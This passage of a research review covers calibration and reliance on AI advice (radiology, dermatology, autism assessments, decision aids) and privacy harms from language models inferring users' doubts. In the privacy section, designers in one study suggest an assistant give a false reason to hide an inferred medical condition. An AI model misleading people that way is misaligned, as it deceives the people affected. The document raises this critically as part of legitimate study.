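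The theorem's one safe exception is that a party can always defer to the other when the other is calibrated and completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other correct only obvious errors. For example, the assistant could rely on its reading of the photograph unless the tenant has the original lease open. To do more than this safely, the assistant needs either errors that are independent of the tenant's or a record of who was right when they disagreed.

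Such a record would let the assistant adjust its confidence based on the user's. In the table, answers the assistant is 70% sure of are right 90 times out of 100 when the user is 90% sure, but only 50 times out of 100 when she is 70% sure. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe earlier work concluding that an AI adviser should be calibrated separately for each level of the person's confidence. This may explain why giving people ordinary calibrated scores hasn't reliably improved their decisions.

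Nalisnick and colleagues also examine systems that pass each question to either the person or the AI. Such a system must identify which questions each answers better, which is impossible if the person relies on information the system can't observe. For example, if only the tenant has seen an amendment to the lease, the assistant can't identify a question that depends on it as one to leave to the tenant.

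### How initial confidence affects reliance

In an ordinary conversation, the assistant gives its answer and the user decides whether to accept it, with no formula to combine the two judgements. Her decision depends partly on how sure she was to begin with. When the AI disagreed with them, the 27 master's students in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* switched to its answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 35.9% at the highest. The odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point on the confidence scale. The group was small, but Takayanagi and colleagues found the same tendency in their larger share-price experiment.

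Confidence also affects whether people ask for advice. In their first experiment, Colombatto and colleagues let 200 people choose whether to get a language model's suggestions for planning four events. People asked for suggestions 81% of the time. Those who were less sure of their own planning asked more often, and their final plans were closer to the model's text.

It makes sense for users to keep their answers more often when they are sure, but only if their confidence reflects how likely they are to be right. The 27 students solved 37% of the puzzles alone, yet rated their confidence at an average of 3.66 out of 5. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, people who received guidance from an AI or from other people had only slight insight into which of their judgements were correct. Their meta-d′, a measure that is zero when confidence doesn't separate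 right answers from wrong ones at all, was 0.13 with AI guidance and 0.09 with human guidance. With ratings like these, a rule that keeps a user's answer when their confidence passes a threshold would do little better than keeping some of the answers at random.

### When the user's confidence moves toward the assistant's

Combining two confidence levels is harder if one influences the other. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li and colleagues found that people's confidence moved toward the AI's average of 80%, whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made it while they watched. Accuracy stayed at about 64%. Some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, so the AI wasn't simply raising everyone's confidence.

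This drift can make a combination rule less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose a person is right 64% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the person is right in only about 31% of cases. But if the person's stated confidence has drifted to 80%, the combined odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the rule treats the disagreement as a tie. Breaking these ties at random would give 72% accuracy overall, compared with 80% from always following the AI. The person's confidence also partly reflects the AI's, so multiplying their odds counts the AI's confidence twice.

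In one version of the experiment, the system made joint decisions by choosing the answer of whichever party was surer. The worse a participant's calibration was, the less accurate the joint decisions tended to be (a correlation of −0.43). In the experiment as a whole, moving toward the AI's confidence level made calibration worse for most people, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI. It improved calibration for the 25 who were overconfident and surer than the AI.

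The drift also spoils later measurements. Before working with the AI, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). The link had disappeared by the middle stage (0.06) and did not return when people worked alone again (0.03). An assistant could correct for the average overconfidence by treating everyone's 80% as 64%, but this wouldn't restore the differences that had helped show who was more accurate. And if it learned in January that the tenant's 70% means 60%, it could no longer rely on that figure after months of confident replies had raised her ratings.

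Other experiments suggest that the drift isn't inevitable. In their second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues gave some people a language model's advice on planning two events, then had everyone plan another event without it. Before planning that last event, the people who had received advice were no more confident in themselves than the others. But they had seen advice only twice, whereas participants in *As Confidence Aligns* had seen the AI's confidence as a percentage 40 times. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found no evidence that an AI that sometimes withheld its advice changed how sure people were of their own answers before they saw any advice. An assistant can look for drift in its own users by occasionally asking how sure they are about questions it hasn't answered, then checking whether they were right.

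### Confidence before and after a language model's advice

In one of the two experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, people could choose whether to take advice, and those who declined it gained more self-confidence from the task than those who took it. The other experiment assigned advice at random, and those who received it gained more. People who decline advice differ from people who want it, so a developer who compared only these two groups could conclude that advice lowers self-confidence when it raises it.

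It is less clear whether advice weakens the link between confidence and quality. In the first experiment, among people who took the advice, those who had been more confident wrote slightly less complete plans. In the second, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and there was no clear sign that advice changed this.

An explanation can raise a user's confidence without making their answer more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the 27 students saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left their confidence almost unchanged. The explanation then raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%). So if the tenant sounds surer after reading a long explanation, the assistant shouldn't take this as a sign that she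 has checked it.

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, divided 342 students at one Chinese university into three equal groups. The students answered questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of claims, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after. One group worked alone, another consulted ChatGPT, and the third consulted ChatGPT and then answered three questions, including what would make them reject its recommendation. Confidence rose by 1.5 points in the group that worked alone, 8.9 in the group that only consulted ChatGPT, and 5.6 in the group that also answered the three questions. Students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations without the three questions and 39.7% with them.

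The size of the benefit from the extra questions is uncertain because some of the paper's figures contradict each other. In the group without the questions, ChatGPT's recommendations were right 66.3% of the time, and the students' final answers reportedly matched them 59% of the time. If the students also accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations, they could have answered at most about 51% of the questions correctly, but the paper reports 72.4%. The figures for the group with the extra questions conflict in the same way.

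### Does adapting advice to confidence help?

There is little evidence that adapting advice to each user's confidence works better than giving everyone the same advice, mainly because researchers have rarely compared the two. For instance, everyone in the group got Ren's extra questions, however sure they were.

In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulated an assistant that decides when to give advice. It estimates whether the user is still paying attention to it and stays silent on familiar tasks, because unnecessary advice would teach the user to ignore it. In one simulation, users made 91% of decisions correctly with this assistant, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. But the researchers used no human participants, assumed that the advice was always right, and built in the rule that unnecessary advice reduces attention. The advantage also disappeared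 when simulated users were right only 80% of the time on familiar tasks, because the best policy was then to advise them every time. The assistant adapted to the user's attention and the task's familiarity, which may be related to the user's confidence but aren't the same thing.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment with real users in which a Llama model adapts its explanations to users' trust. When trust is low, the model explains why its answer may be right, and when trust is high, it gives reasons against the answer. The comparison group gets neither kind of explanation, so if the adaptive group did better, the experiment couldn't show whether the cause was matching explanations to trust or giving explanations at all. Trust in an assistant also differs from confidence in one's own answer, since a user can doubt both her own memory and the chatbot.

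A threshold on the AI's confidence has shown some promise. In a second experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw the AI's probabilities solved 60.5% of the puzzles. The score rose to 69.5% when the researchers recalculated it with a rule that took the AI's answer if its top choice was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's. It accepted more of the AI's correct answers but caught slightly fewer of its mistakes. The rule didn't use the users' confidence, and nobody has tried it on a new group.

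An adaptive assistant would have to do better than one that gives every user the same, most effective kind of help, which can work quite well. In a third experiment in the same paper, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. Explanations didn't produce a similar gain on the visual puzzles, so the kind of task may matter more than the user's confidence when an assistant chooses what to show.

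A fair test would give one group the same advice throughout and another group advice that depends on their stated confidence. A third group would get the adaptive group's mixture of replies in random order, as in the first ITSPOKE experiment, to check whether any benefit comes from matching replies to confidence. The researchers would also need to count separately how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, because an assistant that only made doubtful users more compliant would look successful whenever its advice was mostly right.

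## Evidence from clinics: doctors' confidence and patients' doubts

Clinics are a good place to study whether a person's confidence helps in combining their judgement with an AI's, because doctors make many similar judgements that other specialists can check. Patients are more often unsure what they want, and health researchers have a standard questionnaire for measuring that kind of doubt.

### How well doctors know when they are right

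*Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (Meyer et al., 2013) tested 118 physicians on two easier and two harder written cases. The physicians diagnosed about 55% of the easier cases correctly and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. These ratings alone would have given an assistant little indication that nearly all the diagnoses of the harder cases were wrong.

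In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), 117 hospital residents diagnosed eight written cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 100%. Residents with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate (a correlation of about 0.17). But on average, residents were about 12 points more confident in their own correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones.

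The weak link between confidence and accuracy across residents may be partly due to the small number of cases. A resident who would get half of all such cases right has a 29% chance of getting two or fewer, or six or more, right out of eight, so eight cases are a poor measure of anyone's accuracy. Even so, the results suggest that an assistant should compare a doctor's confidence with her own usual level, not with a colleague's. A rating of 60% is a warning from someone who usually says 80% but reassuring from someone who usually says 50%.

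Doctors who ask for help only when they feel they need it would miss many of their errors. The residents wanted to look something up in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. In about a third of the wrong diagnoses, the resident saw no need for another source.

### Trying to improve doctors' calibration

Staal and colleagues found that residents took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 seconds over wrong ones, probably in part because harder cases take longer. The experiment didn't test whether doctors do better when they slow down and reason more deliberately, as is often suggested. But an assistant that asked "Are you sure?" only after quick answers would often interrupt doctors who were right.

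Telling doctors the correct diagnosis after each case also has mixed results. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, gave 69 first-year residents in general practice 12 difficult cases. The residents rated their confidence from 1 to 9, and about half then saw the correct diagnosis before the next case. Both groups scored 42–43% on average and were somewhat overconfident. Feedback did not significantly improve calibration.

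| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.49 | 5.30 | 1.19 |
| Feedback | 5.90 | 5.11 | 0.79 |

Feedback seems to have lowered residents' confidence mostly when their diagnoses were correct. In a post hoc analysis by Kuhn and colleagues, the feedback group was significantly more underconfident about correct diagnoses. One explanation they suggest is that residents became more cautious about everything because they had seen their mistakes. An earlier study found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration on easy cases, but people who keep learning that they are right can improve their calibration just by raising all their ratings.

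Practice with feedback worked better in the income-guessing experiments by Ma and colleagues, where every question used the same eight facts. The residents' cases ranged from scarlet fever to multiple sclerosis, so learning that one diagnosis was wrong did little to help them with the next. Users of a general assistant also move between unrelated subjects, so their situation is more like the residents'. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that feedback on the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis might help people notice signs that they are going wrong.

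### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how experts combine their own probabilities with an AI's. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible condition, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely the patient was to have it. Labels divided the slider into six ranges, from "highly unlikely" (under 10%) to "highly likely" (90% or more). Radiologists also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

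Some radiologists, chosen at random, could win a $120 bonus. Their chance of winning fell as the average squared error of their probabilities rose. This is similar to paying people by their Brier score, but because the prize is fixed, even a radiologist who dislikes risk does best by reporting what she believes. The bonus had no significant effect on the results.

The radiologists worked under four conditions:

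- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the AI's predictions
- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history
- all three together

The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each of a set of conditions, using only the image. The clinical history gave the radiologists information that the AI didn't have, including vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes.

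Agarwal and colleagues used three designs because a doctor who sees a case twice may remember it. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. In the third, the remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

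Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists set the standard. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with the specialists, who could be wrong, although the main results held up under several other ways of setting the standard.

For the two broad conditions in the main analysis, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a condition from those without it. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the standard by 4%.

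### When the doctor is unsure and the AI is confident

Gains and losses mostly cancel out in the average. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its predicted probability was intermediate. The predictions also seemed to improve accuracy for radiologists who had been unsure on their own and reduce it for those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

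This suggests showing the AI's prediction when the doctor is unsure and the AI is confident. In *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026) summarise a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology paper, and list a ten-percentage-point reduction in errors in such cases. The August 2026 version of the radiology paper reports the effects of the doctor's confidence and the AI's confidence separately, with no figure for the combination, so the ten-point reduction is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment.

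Even the separate result for unsure doctors may overstate the benefit. Agarwal and colleagues sorted cases by the probability a radiologist gave without the AI, then used the same answers as the baseline for measuring the AI's effect. A radiologist who says 50% is 0.5 away from the standard whichever way the case turns out. If she reads the X-ray again and tends to move in the right direction, she will seem to improve, with or without an AI. A radiologist who was confident and right has almost no room to improve on a second reading, but she can look worse. The results sorted by the AI's confidence don't have this problem, because its prediction for each X-ray stayed the same.

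A better test would have doctors read the same cases twice without help, using the first reading to identify the unsure doctors and the second as the baseline. Developers of an assistant face the same problem when they check whether its advice helps doubtful users, since some of those users would have found the right answer on a second try without the advice.

### How the radiologists used the AI's predictions

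To find out why good predictions didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the odds rule from the previous section, in a form that allows for mistakes:

*final odds = (own odds)^d × (AI evidence)^b*.

The AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. Someone who correctly combines the AI's evidence with her own allows for any overlap between them and has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists' answers fitted best with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence (*b*) much less weight than their own (*d*).

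In the earlier example, the tenant is 70% sure of 60 days and the assistant is 80% sure of 30, which should leave her 37% sure of 60. With the radiologists' weights, her odds of 60 are (7/3)^0.88 × (1/4)^0.26, or about 1.47. She would still be 60% sure of 60 days, and would send the wrong notice if the assistant was right.

The AI's predictions sometimes made radiologists less accurate. Underweighting the predictions can't explain this, because it would only have reduced their benefit. Agarwal and colleagues point instead to radiologists treating the AI as an independent source of evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray.

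Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist thinks this patient has a 70% chance of it, and an AI estimates 30%. The AI's estimate should lower hers, because the AI usually gives a figure above 30% when an X-ray looks this suspicious to her. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, she will raise hers instead, because 30% is above the average of 15%.

The radiologists made mistakes of this kind. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, while correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues divided the readings according to what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap:

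| If she ignores the overlap, she moves | Share of readings | Observed change in error with the AI | Change with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, but no further than she should | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| The right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| The wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the standard, so a negative change is an improvement. The three observed changes, weighted by their shares, sum to almost zero, which matches the average result.

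The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they undervalued the AI. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the radiologists' stated probabilities with calibrated ones, the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own view. How much radiologists favoured themselves over the AI therefore depends on how literally one takes their stated probabilities. The model in which they ignore the overlap fitted best even with the calibrated probabilities.

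An assistant could make the overlap easier to see by saying what its answer is based on. If it tells the tenant, "I'm going by the same photograph you sent me", she has a reason not to treat its answer as independent evidence. The experiment didn't test this, but the radiologists already knew that the AI used only the X-ray, so a general notice at the start may not be enough.

### Do better-calibrated doctors gain more?

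In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists, using 15 findings instead of two and counting a probability as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. By this measure, average accuracy rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. Martin then examined which radiologists gained most.

Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the overall average gain of 0.52. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar calibration, since they had more mistakes to correct. To avoid the baseline problem, Martin calculated each radiologist's accuracy and calibration for a given case from their other cases.

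This is some of the most direct evidence that knowing one's own limits helps in using an AI. However, the link with calibration was no longer significant in several alternative analyses, including one that used the expected calibration error, the measure in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The link is also only an association, and radiologists who know when they are likely to be wrong may differ in other ways, such as taking more care. Training people to be better calibrated might therefore not produce the same gain.

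### Assigning each case to the doctor or the AI

If doctors can't combine their judgement with the AI's, a hospital could give each case to either a doctor or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide cases among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs ten dollars per patient and varied the cost of missing a condition.

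For airspace opacity, one of the two main conditions, the AI alone should read almost every case if a miss costs less than 100 dollars. As that cost rises, the share of cases that need a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of them the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every case to an unaided radiologist, the most accurate way of dividing the cases would lead to fewer costly errors and save about five dollars' worth of time per patient.

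The best way to divide cases would be very different if radiologists updated correctly on the AI's predictions. Even at a cost of 10,000 dollars per miss, the AI would read 21% of cases alone to save time, but radiologists who could see its predictions would read the rest. The case for keeping doctor and AI apart therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes in updating, which training might reduce.

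This division depends only on the AI's confidence. Rajpurkar's proposal, as Ramesh and colleagues describe it, also uses the doctor's. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's prediction only when they were unsure. The weakness is that a doctor who was sure but wrong would not see the prediction. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, physicians' confidence barely fell on cases that almost everyone got wrong, so under this proposal many of those who most needed a second opinion would not have seen one.

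The proposed divisions also come from calculations, not trials. Radiologists might read differently if they knew the AI had passed them a case because it was difficult, and Agarwal and colleagues leave this for later work. They also leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI. A chatbot can explain itself and answer questions, while CheXpert gave only probabilities.

Doctors may also change how they use an AI as they get to know it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of its findings to accepting nearly all of them. The increase in agreement doesn't necessarily mean they became more accurate, since they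 could have learned when to trust the AI or just stopped questioning its findings. Either way, a model of how much weight a user gives to advice can go out of date.

### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 223 dermatologists 24 pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw an AI's rating and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five pictures.

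The AI raised the dermatologists' accuracy by only one percentage point, from 63.9% to 64.9%. If they had always copied its answers, they would have been right 79% of the time. When a dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

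The 86% may not reflect good judgement, because people who rarely change their answers will also keep most of their correct ones. The dermatologists gave up a right answer after wrong advice 14% of the time, slightly more often than they corrected a wrong answer after good advice. The scoring may explain some of this, because it counted any rating near the middle of the slider as wrong, so a small shift could turn a right answer into a wrong one. On a finer measure of how far the slider moved, good advice had slightly more influence than bad advice.

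Küper and colleagues inferred the dermatologists' confidence from the slider instead of asking about it, and counted ratings in the outer fifth at either end as confident. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more followed it more, and this link was about equally strong whether or not they were confident. The analysis tested only whether confidence changed the effect of trust, so confidence may still have affected whether they took advice.

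### Autism assessments with a wrong suggestion

Less experienced clinicians may have the opposite problem. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide whether children should have an autism evaluation. Each person read four real case records, two of them with a tool that underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. They also rated their confidence in each decision, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 2.

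Average confidence was 1.33 with the tool and 1.09 without it, while accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the paper's discussion calls the rise in confidence significant. Confidence was about the same when the tool's suggestion was wrong (1.40) as when it was right (1.31).

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Had completed medical training | 9 of 16 decisions correct | 4 of 6 correct |
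| Still in training | 11 of 16 correct | 0 of 4 correct |

The trainees' four errors are worrying, but four decisions are far too few to estimate how often trainees follow bad suggestions. The results for one of the records are also hard to interpret, because the researchers accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism, while the tool suggested that the child did not. Two of the six people who saw the tool's suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who didn't see it.

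Clinicians may also have good reason to be just as confident when the tool is wrong, because they may have seen the error and rejected the suggestion. It would be more useful to compare their confidence with whether their own decisions were right than with whether the tool was. The same applies to an assistant's users, since a tenant may be sure after reading a wrong answer because she has found the mistake.

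### Measuring patients' decisional conflict

A patient choosing between two reasonable treatments may have no correct answer to be confident about. The usual measure of her doubt is the Decisional Conflict Scale, which O'Connor (1995) introduced in *Validation of a Decisional Conflict Scale*. It has 16 statements, such as one about knowing which options are available. In the standard version, the patient rates each from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree", and the score is

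*(sum of the ratings / 16) × 25*.

The resulting score ranges from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). People who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, while those who score above 37.5 tend to put them off or feel unsure about them. These cut-offs can't show whether a particular person is ready to decide.

The statements form five subscales. Four subscales have three statements each and cover how uncertain the person feels, how well informed she feels, how clear she is about her values and how much support she has. The fifth has four statements about whether she feels she has made a good decision, which are awkward to answer before she has chosen anything.

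The subscales are more useful to an assistant than the total. Suppose the tenant answers a version about moving. She rates the items on uncertainty and unclear values 3, those on information and support 1, and those on the quality of the decision 2. Her ratings add up to 32, which gives a score of 50. A neighbour gives the same ratings, except that he is clear about his values (1) and feels badly informed (3). He also scores 50, but he needs facts about the flats, while she needs help working out what matters to her.

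Sixteen statements are too many for most conversations. The SURE test, which Légaré and colleagues (2010) describe in *Are you SURE?*, has four yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the person:

- feels sure about the best choice
- knows the benefits and risks of each option
- is clear about which benefits and risks matter most
- has enough support and advice

One "no" is enough to suggest decisional conflict. An assistant could ask the tenant the same questions in a minute and take a different next step for each "no". If she doesn't know the costs of leaving, it can look them up. If she knows them but can't say whether they matter more than a shorter commute, it can help her compare real alternatives.

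### What decision aids change

Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and help patients consider which benefits and harms matter to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024) reviews 209 trials. Compared with usual care, the aids lowered patients' scores for feeling uninformed by about 10 points out of 100, and for being unclear about their values by about 8.

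These changes are modest. A subscale's score changes by 25 points when a patient moves one step on all three of its statements, so a 10-point fall means patients moved less than half a step per statement on average. If nothing else changed, the two improvements together would lower the total score by (3 × 10 + 3 × 8)/16, or about 3.4 points, compared with the 12.5 points between the two cut-offs.

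The aids also raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100, so patients knew more as well as feeling better informed. In a smaller group of trials, patients who used an aid were about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. But they regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did.

Some trials find no reduction in conflict. In *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Kunneman and colleagues (2020) tested an aid that doctors and patients used together during appointments to decide whether the patient should take medicine to prevent strokes. Conflict was low in both groups, so the aid had little room to lower it. Patients in both groups also estimated their risks inaccurately, so they could feel settled about a choice without understanding one of the main facts behind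 it.

A trial's result therefore depends partly on what the comparison group receives. A decision aid may look useful compared with a rushed appointment but add nothing to a careful discussion. Trials of conversational assistants should also include the harder comparison. If a chatbot lowers conflict no more than a two-page leaflet with the same information, the conversation itself hasn't helped.

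### Whether less conflict means a better decision

In *Rethinking the Objectives of Decision Aids*, Nelson and colleagues (2007) question whether reducing decisional conflict is a suitable goal. Some conflict is a reasonable response to a hard choice. A patient who has never heard of a treatment's side effects may feel no conflict until someone explains them. The explanation can improve her decision even as it raises her conflict score.

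The tenant's score could fall for good or bad reasons. She might learn that leaving early costs one month's rent and realise she would gladly pay it. Or the assistant might tell her that most people are happy after moving, which would settle her mind without telling her anything about the flat or herself. Both could lower her score by the same amount. If people form preferences while answering questions, as Slovic argues, even a well-meant exercise might make her feel surer by creating the preference it was supposed to uncover.

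Developers who use the scale should therefore measure what users know as well as how they feel. An assistant could ask the tenant what she would lose by leaving or by staying, and check whether her choice fits the priorities she gave earlier.

Some choices would remain unsettled after the checks. If the tenant knows the costs, has visited both flats and is still torn, a high score may accurately reflect a close decision. The assistant can tell her that the options look evenly matched and ask whether she needs to decide now. Asking more questions just to lower the score would waste her time.

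## Privacy of inferred beliefs and doubts

To help someone decide, an assistant needs to know what they are undecided about, which they may not have told anyone else. Suppose a tenant holds her lease jointly with her husband. She asks whether one of them can give notice without the other, and what a one-bedroom flat costs nearby. She hasn't mentioned her marriage, but an assistant could infer that she is thinking of leaving him.

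### What a record of doubts reveals

Family and friends often know a person's settled views, such as her religion or how she votes, but a record of her doubts can show that she no longer quite believes what she still tells other people. For example, a church elder might ask an assistant how people tell their parents that they have stopped believing. A patient who accepted a diagnosis in front of her doctor might ask three times whether the test could be wrong, and a party member might keep asking what the other side would do about taxes.

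A user whose questions suggest doubt may just be curious. Many real doubts pass without anyone else noticing, but an assistant's record of a doubt can remain after the user no longer has it. The record also shows who might be open to persuasion, and on what subject.

### What language models can infer from ordinary text

Most research in this area concerns stable facts about people rather than their doubts. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) found that language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. Their first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do the work. *GraphProfiler* (2026) reports a success rate of 86.7% for eight attributes on a benchmark of synthetic posts. In the most extreme case reported in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*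 (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single exchange.

People can reveal their views on a subject without discussing it. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) finds that models can identify people's politics from posts that aren't about politics, and that they do much better when they combine guesses from many posts. An assistant with months of a user's messages has plenty of material to combine in this way.

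Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated things like their age, gender or religion, then asked a Llama model to infer three attributes from the rest. The scores are weighted F1 scores, in which larger groups count for more:

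| | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The paper isn't consistent about whether the researchers also removed place names, and leaving them in would have made countries much easier to guess. The model's errors followed stereotypes. It took technical questions as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. It identified only half of the women as women, got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

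For 212 of the Indian users, the model also guessed religion, scoring 0.71, and vote in the 2024 election, scoring 0.52. The religion score is less impressive than it looks, because if 80% of the group shared one religion, a program that always named it would also score 0.71.

None of these studies measured whether a model could tell that someone was wavering. Detecting doubt is probably harder, since the chat models that Sicilia and Alikhani tested could barely estimate how certain people were of their own feelings. It is also harder to check. Doering and colleagues point out that real records of behaviour aren't labelled with what people believed, so a model that seems to infer beliefs may only have learned a pattern that tends to accompany them.

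Mistakes would therefore be common, and false alarms would be a bigger problem than with unsure students, because these doubts are rarer. If 2% of users are losing their faith, a detector that flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else will be wrong about three in four of the people it flags. In a strict religious community, a false flag could do as much damage as a true one and would be hard to disprove.

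### From a message to a disclosure

The tenant's question about joint notice could cause harm at several points:

| Step | What happens | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Message | She asks whether one joint tenant can give notice | Anyone who sees the chat can draw their own conclusion |
| Inference | The assistant concludes that her marriage is in trouble | She may only be taking a job in another city, and gets unwanted sympathy |
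| Storage | It saves the note "Considering separation" | The note remains after she has changed her mind, or was never true |
| Reuse | It suggests holidays for one, or an advertiser shows her divorce lawyers | Her husband sees the suggestion on a shared screen |
| Disclosure | The company shares the note, loses it in a breach or hands it to a court | The note becomes evidence of something she never said |

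An assistant can reveal what it has inferred about a user without showing anyone its record. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 26 practitioners, with engineers and designers working in pairs, to imagine everyday AI that infers people's mental states. In one scenario, an assistant proposes a trip to three friends. Two agree, Lily stays quiet, and the assistant books everything.

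The practitioners considered using Lily's facial expressions, private messages, photo albums and medical records to help the assistant notice her reluctance. One pair had it infer from her medical information that she was in pain, and suggest a different plan. They then saw that explaining the new plan would reveal her pain to her friends. One of them concluded that the AI would have to "come up with a different reason", which would mislead everyone.

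The practitioners also worried that Lily had no way to stop the monitoring. Most of their designs suggested something or asked for confirmation before acting, which limits the damage from a wrong guess. But asking for confirmation can itself disclose the guess, for example if the tenant's husband is reading over the tenant's shoulder when the assistant asks, "Are you thinking of leaving your husband?" Wang and colleagues had told participants to ignore real-world constraints, so these designs aren't evidence of what companies are building. The researchers recommend using signals a product already receives rather than adding new ways to watch people.

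### How users react to inferences

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chats. Participants rated 215 inferences. They were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that they found both intrusive and surprising.

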